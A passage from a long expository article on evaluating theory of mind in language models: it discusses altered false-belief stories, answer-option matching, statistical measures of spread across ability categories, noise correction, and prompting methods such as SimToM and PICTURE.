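Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a program correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but can't do 213 × 261, nobody would say that it has learned 99% of multiplication. In a reply that Sarıtaş and colleagues quote, Kosinski pointed out that Ullman had used only two of the forty tasks and that all eight altered stories were about true beliefs. That is fair, and a model that always named the real contents or location would have passed Ullman's test. But GPT-3.5 passed the original false-belief stories and failed the altered ones,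 which together suggest that it was using a template. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, note that Kosinski included control trials to exclude simple rules, and they suggest also testing for learned associations.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) extended the stress tests to a wider set of tasks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. The researchers found that models failed on altered examples and concluded that shallow rules could explain the models' apparent ability. In one of the stories, an engineer finds a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". Her boss tells her to ignore the label, and then she reads it. Hu and colleagues point out that the story introduces the label with the words "yet, confusingly", which may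 itself create a bias.

Some of these failures don't come from misunderstanding belief. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models went wrong. Models had often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Stating such implications outright fixed many of the errors. This doesn't explain the errors about Mark or the Sam who filled the bag herself, since neither has to see through anything.

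Altered stories are also harder for people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did as well as or better than people on ordinary false-belief tasks. According to Hu and colleagues, the people in that study did worse when the stories were altered, though still better than the models. Ullman's paper had no human comparison, so it probably overstated how trivial the changes were.

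### Newer models on altered stories

Ullman's stories are now public, so a newer model could pass them from memory. Hu and colleagues add that companies can keep updating a model on questions it failed, which raises its score without making it better at new ones. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of changes for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude on these stories, running Claude both with and without reasoning. Answers earned full, half or no credit, depending partly on the explanation.

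| Model | Labels, testimony and phone calls (5 stories) | Object visible on return (2 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, no reasoning | 70% | 0% |

The first column, which also includes a transparent shoe box, shows a large improvement on GPT-3.5. Reasoning also seems to have helped. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, writes a label on it and then reads "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, saying the label would override his memory. Asked why, it changed its answer to toys. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. But each score is based on very few questions. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a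 new version of the question about the person who moved the object, but they report no scores for it.

In one of the two stories that no model solved, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that solving it requires picturing the room, where the flower is in plain view. But the story's wording may partly explain the wrong answers. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room. The new version leaves this out and includes a statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which many human readers would take as a hint that he is mistaken.

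De Haan and colleagues also reprint results that other researchers obtained on a reworded version of ToMi, the older benchmark about moved objects. These results are harder to reconcile with a general gain in robustness:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
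| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to nearly perfect, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell by almost the same amount, and its average was 64.0% at both the lowest and the highest setting. It had apparently become more inclined to answer that the character was mistaken, regardless of the story. A benchmark with only false-belief questions would have shown this change as an improvement. GPT-4o had the opposite tendency, to answer according to what was actually true in the story. The trade-off isn't universal, since o1 scored higher on true beliefs at high effort (49.0%) than at low effort (37.0%) and stayed above 95% on false ones.

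### Answer options

Answer options help most when a model can match the right one to the text. Matching can also produce wrong answers, as in one of ToMBench's questions about pretend play. Tinklo, a robot on a space station who knows nothing about plants, sways and bends in a way that the story compares to flowers in the wind. Asked what the robot is imitating, a small model called ChatGLM3-6B chose "Sunflowers swaying in the wind". The right answer is a robot bending over to pick things up, which is something Tinklo knows about. This is a knowledge question, but the same matching would give the right answer to any belief question whose correct option echoes the story.

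Gong and colleagues tested the effect of options directly by removing all fifteen from each Hi-ToM question, so that models had to name the container themselves:

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 55.7% | 51.0% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models match options instead of deducing the answer. They read the models' written reasoning and found that, when options were present, it often jumped between them in search of a justification. This habit lowered the two reasoning models' scores on Hi-ToM, so the options can't explain their high belief scores there. Only Qwen3-8B without reasoning seems to have gained from the options, by about five points. Checking fifteen containers also takes many words, so the limit on answer length may account for part of the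 reasoning models' improvement when the options were removed.

Gong and colleagues had models reason without the answer options and then showed them the options at the end. This raised scores on Hi-ToM but didn't help on ToMBench or ToMATO, where many questions have several reasonable answers. In one ToMBench story, Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. A model working without the options concluded that the smile might be a signal to go to the park, which none of the four options mentioned. On questions like this, the model can use the options to work out what kind of answer is expected, so the score partly measures how well it recognises a good explanation, which is easier than coming up with one.

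### Old and new types of question

CogToM can be used to compare familiar kinds of task with unfamiliar ones because it includes both task types from earlier benchmarks and new ones. Tong and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the 22 models they tested on each question. For the existing task types, these averages cluster between 90% and 100%. For the new types, they are spread much more widely, and a substantial share are below 60%.

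Nearly all the questions were newly written, including those of the existing types, so models can't have memorised the answers. They may have learned how to handle the existing types of task. The new types could also be harder, though apparently not for people. Pairs of human annotators agreed on more than 90% of the answers in a group of mostly new tasks where models averaged between 30% and 80%.

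The comparison is weaker evidence about belief than about benchmarks in general, because the new question types cover several categories, including desire, intention and knowledge. Models averaged about 50% on one new knowledge task, in which people learn of an object through a single sense and get the wrong idea of it, like the blind men and the elephant. Tong and colleagues chose the new types partly to fill gaps in earlier benchmarks, so these types aren't a random sample of unfamiliar questions.

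### Reading a belief score

Shortcuts raise some category scores more than others. The template for moved objects helps with belief questions in ToMBench, but there is no comparable rule for choosing the best way to persuade a father to visit an amusement park. Without the 600 templated questions, GPT-4's belief score would fall from 83.9% to 74.8%, roughly level with its 76.7% for emotion. Newer models have a larger lead on belief, but it's unclear how much of it would remain because Gong and colleagues don't report scores for each ability. ToMATO has no moved-object stories, and the same models do relatively poorly on belief there. This fits the idea that the template helps them but doesn't prove it, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

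One reply is that people use shortcuts too. Most adults have memorized 7 × 8, but that doesn't mean they can't multiply. Newer models also handle most of the changes that GPT-3.5 failed on, so they have learned something broader than one template. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two questions, whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it reaches them in the same way. Answering the first is enough to predict how a model will do on similar stories, and a high belief score is good evidence for that purpose. The second matters more when a model faces situations that don't fit any test template.

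A belief score is more informative when the benchmark also reports results on true-belief versions of the same stories, because readers can then see a shift like o3-mini's.

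## Measuring the spread between categories

A category profile contains five or six numbers, and people comparing models usually want one number for how uneven it is. Several measures provide one, but they sometimes differ on which of two models is more even, and some don't reflect how accurate a model is overall.

### Summarising a profile

In these formulas, $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are a model's accuracies in $K$ categories, and $\bar a$ is their plain mean, the macro-average. The last two columns show each formula's value for the category scores that Gong and colleagues report for GPT-4o.

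| Measure | Formula | ToMBench | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | $\bar a$ | 76.4% | 82.2% |
| Range | $\max_k a_k - \min_k a_k$ | 28.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Standard deviation | $\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}$ | 9.9 points | 2.3 points |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | $\sigma / \bar a$ | 0.129 | 0.028 |
| Lowest category | $\min_k a_k$ | 62.4% | 80.5% |
| Generalized mean, with $p = -1$ | $\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$ | 75.1% | 82.2% |

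The standard deviation here divides by $K$. Many statistics programs divide by $K-1$ instead, which gives 10.8 and 2.6 points, so a paper should state which version it used.

The range is the easiest measure to understand, but it depends only on the highest and lowest category scores. Suppose one model scores 90% in one category, 60% in another and 75% in the other four, while a second model scores 90% in three categories and 60% in three. Both have a range of 30 points, but the standard deviation, which uses every category, is 8.7 points for the first model and 15 for the second.

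Neither measure depends on how high the scores are. A model that scores 40% in every category has a spread of zero, and so does one that scores 90%. A model can reduce its spread by getting worse. If GPT-4o's belief score on ToMBench fell from 90.9% to 78.2% and nothing else changed, its standard deviation would fall from 9.9 to 7.6 points.

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the same standard deviation gives a stronger model a lower CV. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that averages 50% accuracy has a CV of 0.20, and one that averages 80% has a CV of 0.125. Calculating the CV from error rates, however, makes the stronger model look less even. The standard deviations are still 10 points, but the mean error rates are 50% and 20%, so the CVs are 0.20 and 0.50.

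Gaps in percentage points are generally misleading near the top of the scale. A model that scores 98% on desire and 90% on belief has a gap of 8 points, but its error rate is five times as high on belief (10% against 2%). Scores of 58% and 50% are also 8 points apart, but the error rate on belief is only about 1.2 times as high (50% against 42%).

Spread tends to shrink as models improve. If a new version of GPT-4o halved its error rate in every ToMBench category, the standard deviation of its category scores would also halve, to 4.9 points, but the model would still make four times as many mistakes on knowledge as on belief. One remedy is to compare log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, although these are undefined for a perfect score. In log-odds, the gap between 98% and 90% is 1.69, while the gap between 58% and 50% is 0.32.

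The score in the lowest category does depend on the overall level of accuracy. It is the right measure when a model's weakest area determines whether anyone can use it, but it leaves out all the other categories.

A generalized mean is a compromise between the macro-average and the lowest category score, with an exponent $p$ that sets how much the low scores count. It equals the macro-average at $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and it approaches the lowest score as $p$ falls further. For the invented Model A from the first section (90%, 50% and 40%), the harmonic mean is 53.5%, well below the macro-average of 60%. For Model B (70%, 80% and 90%), it is 79.2%, close to the macro-average of 80%. The disadvantage of a generalized mean is that it mixes level and evenness, so a rise could come from either.

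### Two measures from outside theory of mind

Two papers from 2026 offer more elaborate measures, though neither team designed its measure for theory of mind. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, tested 304 models on Chinese-language questions in 22 areas of ability, from domains such as medicine, law and mathematics. They call their measure **Capability Inconsistency**:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2}}{\bar s + 0.1}$$

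Here $s_k$ is the model's score in area $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusted for the area's difficulty. Fang and colleagues estimate that difficulty from the average score of ten top models. Apart from this adjustment, the measure is the coefficient of variation with 0.1 added to the mean, which keeps the value from becoming extremely large for very weak models. The added 0.1 reduces the result by two thirds for a model that averages 0.05, but by only a ninth for one that averages 0.8.

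Fang and colleagues chose the coefficient of variation partly because it doesn't change when all of a model's scores rise or fall in proportion. Adding 0.1 partly removes this property, since halving every score now lowers the result. They present the measure as a descriptive diagnostic and mention that the range, the Gini coefficient or an entropy measure could serve the same purpose. Without the difficulty adjustment, GPT-4o's value would be 0.114 on ToMBench and 0.025 on ToMATO.

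Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, were interested in how a model's success is distributed over individual questions. They reworded each question several times and recorded the share of wordings that the model answered correctly. Their measure of **effective breadth** is

$$B = \frac{1}{1 + \text{CV}^2}$$

where the CV is taken across questions. If a model has the same success rate on 30 of 100 questions and always fails on the other 70, $B$ is exactly 0.30.

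The formula also works for categories, where $K \times B$ is an effective number of categories. For GPT-4o, it is 5.9 out of 6 on ToMBench and 5.0 out of 5 on ToMATO. A range of 28.5 points barely lowers $B$, because squaring a CV of 0.129 gives 0.017. The measure suits data with many zero scores, but category accuracies are rarely near zero. Like the CV, $B$ also does not depend on the overall level of accuracy, so a model with 40% accuracy in every category gets a perfect 1.

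All these measures count every category equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weighting is a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally, not a neutral choice. He recommends reporting the equally weighted score next to one with other weights. When Fang and colleagues recalculated their ranking with weights that favoured general, professional or reasoning skills, the average model moved by up to 11.4 places.

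The right weights depend on what people ask the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge that has a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Similarly, if half of a service's questions were like ToMBench's desire questions and the rest were split equally among the other five categories, GPT-4o would get about 72% right, not 76%.

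### GPT-4o's two profiles

The standard deviation of GPT-4o's accuracy across mental-state categories is more than four times as large on ToMBench as on ToMATO. The spread depends on the test as well as the model, so it makes no sense to call GPT-4o balanced or unbalanced without naming the test.

One way to separate the two is to look at how other models did on the same questions. This table shows how far GPT-4o was ahead of the average of the other eight models that Gong and colleagues tested:

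| Category | Lead on ToMBench | Lead on ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| Desire | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Emotion | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Intention | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| Non-literal communication | 0.4 | – |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The standard deviation falls from 9.9 to 2.9 points on ToMBench and from 2.3 to 1.5 on ToMATO. Most of GPT-4o's unevenness on ToMBench is therefore due to some categories being harder for all these models. Knowledge is GPT-4o's lowest-scoring category there, but also the one where it is furthest ahead of the other models.

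The adjustment also changes how well the two profiles match. Reynolds suggests testing a profile's stability by measuring it again under changed conditions and correlating the two sets of scores. Across the five categories that ToMBench and ToMATO share, GPT-4o's raw scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of about −0.5, while its leads over the other models have a correlation of about 0.7. The same calculation with DeepSeek-V3's leads gives about −0.3. Five categories are too few to support much of a conclusion about whether the adjustment reveals a stable pattern of strengths that the raw scores hid.

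Comparing a model only with other models hides any weakness they all share. If every language model did very badly on knowledge questions, no model's adjusted profile would show it. Comparing the model with people avoids this problem. The **human gap** in category $k$ is $h_k - a_k$, where $h_k$ is the human score, and it is positive where people do better.

The graduate students whom Chen and colleagues tested on ToMBench also did worse on knowledge questions than on belief questions, scoring about 79% and 88% with every question weighted equally. GPT-4o scored 3 points higher than the students on belief and 17 points lower on knowledge. The students' gap between the two categories was therefore about a third of GPT-4o's 28.5-point gap, although they took the test in Chinese.

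On ToMATO, subtracting the human scores makes GPT-4o look less even. These are the second-order questions, with human scores from Shinoda and colleagues:

| Category of the inner state | GPT-4o | People | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 76.7% | 87.5% | 10.8 |
| Desire | 83.6% | 84.4% | 0.8 |
| Emotion | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.0 |
| Intention | 74.4% | 93.8% | 19.4 |
| Knowledge | 80.7% | 87.5% | 6.8 |
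| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

GPT-4o scores about the same as people on emotion and far below them on intention, although its scores in the two categories are only 7 points apart. But the human scores are based on only 32 questions per category, so each could easily be 5 points too high or too low. Some of the 7.1-point spread in the gaps between model and human scores is therefore noise in the human data.

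### How much spread comes from chance

Every category score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a category accuracy is

$$\text{SE}_k = \sqrt{\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of questions. Consider a perfectly even model whose true accuracy is 75% in all six categories, and a benchmark with 100 questions in each. The standard error is 4.3 points, so the six measured scores will differ although the model's ability doesn't. On average the highest and lowest scores will be about 11 points apart, the standard deviation will be about 4 points, and the lowest category will score around 69.5%. A careless reader would conclude that the model has a weakness.

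The spread is harder to measure when categories are small. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, warn that results for a narrow skill are unreliable when few questions test it, and they set a minimum of 19 questions per skill. If true accuracy is 75%, a score based on 19 right-or-wrong questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With that much error, a test can reveal a very large weakness but can't reliably rank categories.

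Noise can only add to the expected variance between categories, so the correction is to subtract its estimated contribution:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}} = \sigma^2 - \frac{K-1}{K} \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{SE}_k^2$$

The factor $(K-1)/K$ appears because noise moves the mean as well as the individual scores. If the variance is calculated with a divisor of $K-1$ instead of $K$, the factor disappears and the correction is to subtract the mean squared standard error. A negative result means the observed spread is no larger than chance would produce, and is usually reported as zero.

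In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) applied a correction of this kind to betting games. They had twelve language models play fifty computer-generated games and measured how much each model's strength varied from game to game, after accounting for its overall strength. The observed variance was 0.48. They estimated that 0.22 of this, nearly half, was noise from the limited number of matches, which left 0.26.

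The correction is small for GPT-4o. The standard deviation of its accuracy across categories falls from 9.9 to 9.6 points on ToMBench. On ToMATO, it falls from 2.3 to 2.0, assuming that the roughly 5,400 questions are split evenly among the categories. Noise accounts for less than 5% of the variance on ToMBench but about a fifth on ToMATO, where the real spread is smaller.

Both results rely on standard errors that are too small, because the questions aren't independent. ToMBench asks six questions about each of its moved-object stories, and a model that misreads a story may get several of them wrong. With $m$ questions per story, the squared standard error grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same story. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the squared standard error would be 2.5 times as large with six questions per story. Applying the same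 factor to ToMATO would reduce GPT-4o's corrected standard deviation from 2.0 to 1.6 points.

**Bootstrapping by story** avoids the need to guess $\rho$. The researcher draws stories at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and keeps all the questions that belong to each one. They then recalculate the accuracy of every category, and repeat this a few thousand times. The variation in a category's accuracy across repetitions gives its standard error. Shadarevian and colleagues did the equivalent for games. They had each pair of models play the same deal twice, with the seats swapped, and always resampled the two matches together.

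The average spread across these bootstrap repetitions is too high to use as an estimate, because each new sample adds noise to scores that already contain some. It is safer to take the standard errors from the bootstrap and use them in the correction.

Resampling stories also leaves out the effect of wording. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Faghih and colleagues found that a typical model answered 37% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Running the same model twice on identical text, with settings meant to remove randomness, still changed the result for 1% to 2% of the wordings in a mathematics test. The standard error therefore understates the uncertainty in a category score from one run of one wording.

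### Guessing and question difficulty

Categories can also differ because some are easier to guess. The standard adjustment for a category with chance level $c$ is

$$a' = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

which gives 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect score. A score of 60% becomes 47% if every question has four options, but only 38% if a mixture of two and four options puts the chance level at 35%.

Adjusting for chance changes the spread even when the chance level is the same for every category. All ToMATO questions have four options, so the adjustment increases every difference by a third, and GPT-4o's standard deviation rises from 2.3 to 3.1 points. Adjusted and unadjusted figures are therefore not comparable. Adjusted scores can also be negative, which makes the harmonic mean meaningless. For example, the median on CogToM's percept questions falls from about 20% to −7%.

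The formula assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer, but real models do better than that. The simple word-matching program that Shinoda and colleagues tried on ToMATO scored 36.8%. Using that score as the baseline instead of 25% would raise GPT-4o's standard deviation to 3.6 points. Ideally, a benchmark would report this baseline for each category, because word-matching may help more in some categories than in others.

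Differences in difficulty between categories are harder to correct for. Subtracting the average of other models, as in the table of GPT-4o's leads, works only if every category separates strong models from weak ones equally well. But belief and knowledge separate these nine models most widely on ToMATO, so a strong model such as GPT-4o will be furthest ahead in those categories even if it has no special talent for either.

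*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that deals with both problems. Its program estimates each question's difficulty and its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates test-takers who have the skill from those who lack it. It then estimates each model's ability in each skill from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. A wrong answer to a question that nearly everyone fails has little effect on the estimate.

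The method was trained on 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from general benchmarks, and repeating the training gave nearly the same ability estimates (an average correlation of 0.96). Theory-of-mind papers usually test between nine and twenty-odd models, too few to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of thousands of questions with any confidence. The method also depends on sensible labels. Human annotators accepted 84% of the links between questions and skills in the sample they checked.

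### Are the categories separate abilities?

A spread between categories is interesting only if the categories measure different abilities. If belief and desire questions drew on the same ability, a gap between them would show only that one set was harder.

Psychologists face the same issue with people. In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019), Katherine Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay compared the same people's scores on a range of tests and found little relation between them. If theory of mind were one ability, people who did well on one test would usually do well on the others.

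Weak correlations between tests don't prove that the abilities are separate, because unreliable tests lower the measured correlation. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.8 but each test has a reliability of only 0.5, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. Weak correlations also don't support the particular division into belief, desire, emotion and so on, because two belief tests may correlate as weakly with each other as a belief test does with an emotion test.

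We can check that last possibility for language models using the nine models in Gong and colleagues. If "belief" named a distinct ability, a model's belief score on one benchmark should correlate more closely with its belief score on another than with its scores in other categories on the same benchmark. The opposite is true of ToMATO. Across the nine models, belief scores on ToMATO correlate at 0.92 to 0.97 with scores in each of the other four ToMATO categories but at only 0.57 with belief scores on ToMBench, so the choice of benchmark affects how the models compare more than the category does.

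Nine models, two of them counted twice, are a small sample, so the exact values aren't very reliable. The categories on ToMBench are also less alike. Belief correlates at 0.44 with knowledge there and at 0.85 with emotion. The low correlation with knowledge is not surprising, because most of the knowledge questions are about words like "some" and "almost".

Larger studies in other fields have gone both ways. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, found that a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance between 83 models over six domains. In Fang and colleagues' 22 areas, by contrast, the average correlation between two areas was only 0.26. *BenchScope* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many independent abilities a benchmark measures. It starts from a table of which models passed which questions, removes the average difficulty of each question, and splits the remaining variation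 into independent components of size $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$:

$$\text{effective dimensionality} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The result is 1 if one component accounts for everything and 6 if six components are equally large. The paper describes the result as an upper bound that depends on which models were tested. A value close to 1 for a theory-of-mind benchmark would be strong evidence against treating its categories as separate abilities.

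Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 language models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets, labelled each dataset with the ATOMS categories it covers, and found that the labels helped to predict accuracy. The best prediction used every category except belief and knowledge, although several other combinations did about as well. Percept was the most useful label. This shows that datasets with different labels differ in difficulty, which is compatible with a single underlying ability.

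Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested, in 20 of the models, whether different abilities depend on the same units. They found the units that respond differently to stories that require thinking about minds than to similar stories that don't, then switched them off, limiting this to 1% of all units. Accuracy fell both on theory-of-mind questions and on questions about what speakers mean, such as irony. It fell less when they switched off the same number of the least responsive units. Non-literal communication is one of the ATOMS categories, so this is some evidence that it shares units with the others.

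The shared part may not be specific to minds, however. In the models tested, switching off these units had a similar effect on a task that only requires keeping track of objects. The overlap was also incomplete. Units found with stories about a speaker's intention were concentrated in the last layers, whereas those found with belief stories were in the middle and late layers.

On current evidence, the category labels are best treated as descriptions of questions. A gap between a model's belief and desire scores shows that the model did better on one set of questions than on the other. Concluding that it reflects a difference between two abilities requires further evidence, such as the same gap on several benchmarks with different formats.

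### A minimum report

A paper that makes a claim about balance should give readers enough to check it:

- For each category, the accuracy, the number of questions, the number of separate stories and the chance level. Large mixed categories also need scores for the abilities within them.
- The macro-average, the standard deviation and the lowest category, side by side. The paper should say whether the standard deviation divides by $K$ or $K-1$, and give it before and after the correction for noise.
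- Standard errors from bootstrapping by story.
- Scores for people and for several other models on the same questions, in the same language.
- The same analysis on a second benchmark that labels its questions in a different way.
- The model's answer to every question, so that others can try different weights and measures.

GPT-4o has a macro-average of 76.4% on ToMBench, with a standard deviation across categories of 9.6 points after correction (dividing by $K$). Its lowest category is knowledge, at 62.4% on 290 questions. The standard deviation is only 2.9 points relative to eight other models, and 2.0 points on ToMATO.

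## Does a narrower spread show better reasoning?

On its own, a narrower spread between categories is weak evidence of better reasoning. The spread can shrink because accuracy rose in the model's weakest categories or because it fell in the strongest, and the published results include examples of both.

### Four ways to narrow a profile

Take an invented model that scores 60% on belief, 75% on desire and 90% on emotion. Each of the other rows changes one thing:

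| | Belief | Desire | Emotion | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 12.2 |
| Belief improves | 75% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 7.1 |
| Emotion gets worse | 60% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 7.1 |
| Every category moves towards 100% | 76% | 85% | 94% | 85% | 7.3 |
| The model learns the format of the belief questions | 73% | 75% | 90% | 79% | 7.5 |

The mean is enough to identify the model that got worse on emotion. In the next row, every category has two-fifths fewer mistakes, perhaps because the questions were easier. The ratio of belief errors to emotion errors is unchanged, so belief is as weak relative to emotion as before.

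The last row is harder to detect. If the belief questions have four options, a score of 60% fits a model that can work out 47% of the answers and guesses the rest. If it then learns to rule out two wrong options in every question because they name containers that never appear in the story, it guesses between two options instead of four. Its score rises to 73%, although it is no better at working out what anyone believes. Its profile is almost the same as that of the model that did improve on belief, and no formula applied to these three numbers can separate the two.

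### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

These are Qwen3-8B's category scores from Gong and colleagues with reasoning switched off and on, in per cent:

| Qwen3-8B | Belief | Desire | Emotion | Intention | Knowledge | Non-literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench, reasoning off | 65.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| ToMBench, reasoning on | 83.3 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 74.5 |
| ToMATO, reasoning off | 65.6 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 64.6 | – |
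| ToMATO, reasoning on | 60.5 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 64.2 | 60.8 | – |

On ToMBench, reasoning raised five of the six scores and nearly doubled the spread. Most of the extra spread comes from belief, which rose from the middle of the six scores to the highest. The model answered about 156 more belief questions correctly, far more than chance could explain. It also answered about 22 fewer of the 290 knowledge questions correctly, which could partly be luck. Even if its knowledge score had stayed at 55.5%, the standard deviation would have grown from 6.1 to 8.8 points.

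With the larger Qwen3-32B included, the same switch produces every combination of better or worse and wider or narrower:

| | Macro-average, off → on | Standard deviation, off → on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on ToMBench | 65.8 → 68.6 | 6.1 → 11.0 | Better and wider |
| Qwen3-32B on ToMBench | 71.5 → 73.3 | 12.8 → 11.2 | Better and narrower |
| Qwen3-8B on ToMATO | 70.7 → 65.0 | 4.6 → 4.1 | Worse and narrower |
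| Qwen3-32B on ToMATO | 73.3 → 71.6 | 3.3 → 4.3 | Worse and wider |

Some of these changes in spread are small enough to be noise, especially on ToMATO. But the first and third rows together are evidence that spread is not a good guide to reasoning. The two models' results also differ on ToMBench's knowledge questions, where reasoning lowered the smaller model's score by 7.6 points and raised the larger model's by 7.2.

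Most of the smaller model's losses on ToMATO came from reasoning that went on too long, so they probably don't mean that it understands conversations less well when it reasons. Gong and colleagues wrote a program that makes the model answer when it is about to write "wait" for the third time, because that word usually marks the start of another round of checking. This raised Qwen3-8B's overall ToMATO score from 64.8% to 70.0%, almost the 70.5% it gets without reasoning.

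### Prompts that separate what a character knows from what the reader knows

Several methods aim specifically at belief questions, and they show what happens to the other categories when accuracy on belief questions improves. The simplest methods change only the prompt. In SimToM, which Alex Wilf and colleagues published in 2024, the model first rewrites the story to keep only the events the character knows about, then answers the question from the shortened version. For Ann and the shed key, the first step should delete the event where Bob moves the key to the drawer, which leaves the tin as the only possible answer.

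In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) argue that deleting events from the story itself causes mistakes. They checked the stories that GPT-3.5 Turbo had shortened using SimToM for 50 false-belief questions. In 18% of cases the model had kept an event the character didn't know about, and in 30% it had removed one the character did know about. Their method, PICTURE, leaves the story whole and asks the model to write down what the character does and doesn't know before it answers ("Ann does not know that Bob moved the key"). With PICTURE, the two error rates fell to 2% and 6%.

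These are GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on ToMi, the older benchmark of moved-object stories, and on the three ToMBench categories that Jeon and Lee report:

| | Plain prompt | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, false belief | 64.6% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| ToMi, true belief | 69.8% | 51.0% | 71.9% |
| ToMBench, intention | 62.7% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| ToMBench, desire | 61.1% | 58.6% | 63.0% |
| ToMBench, non-literal communication | 71.5% | 69.6% | 77.1% |

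SimToM's gain on false beliefs roughly matches its loss on true ones, which suggests that it mostly made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer that a character is mistaken. The deleting may not be the cause, because both methods also give the model a short set of rules. When Jeon and Lee added such rules to the plain prompt without any deleting, the true-belief score fell to 48.3%. PICTURE also uses the rules but avoids the loss. It did better still with GPT-4o, raising false-belief accuracy from 80.2% to 90.5% and true-belief accuracy from 64.2% to 91.1%.

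The ToMBench gains are small, between two and six points. Jeon and Lee suggest that few of the questions in these categories involve a false belief, so the method has less to correct. That explanation is sensible, but it raises a problem for treating balance as a goal. A method that fixes one specific step should help most in the categories that depend on that step, and if the model was already strong in those, its accuracy will become more uneven across categories.

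On OpenToM, a benchmark of longer stories that also asks about characters' attitudes, PICTURE raised GPT-3.5's $F_1$ score on all seven question types, but the standard deviation across types rose from 7.8 to 14.3 points. The score for simple first-order questions about location rose from 43.9 to 85.4, while the score for attitudes rose only from 41.0 to 52.1. The more even profile is worse here because it is lower on every question type.

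Part of the prompt's benefit may come just from mentioning the character's point of view. When Jeon and Lee replaced the prompt's main instruction on ToMi with "Completely ignore what {character} thinks", where the braces stand for the character's name, GPT-3.5 still got 76.7% of the false-belief questions right, well above its score with the plain prompt. When they used an irrelevant remark about the weather instead, it scored 57.8%.

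### Keeping an explicit record of beliefs

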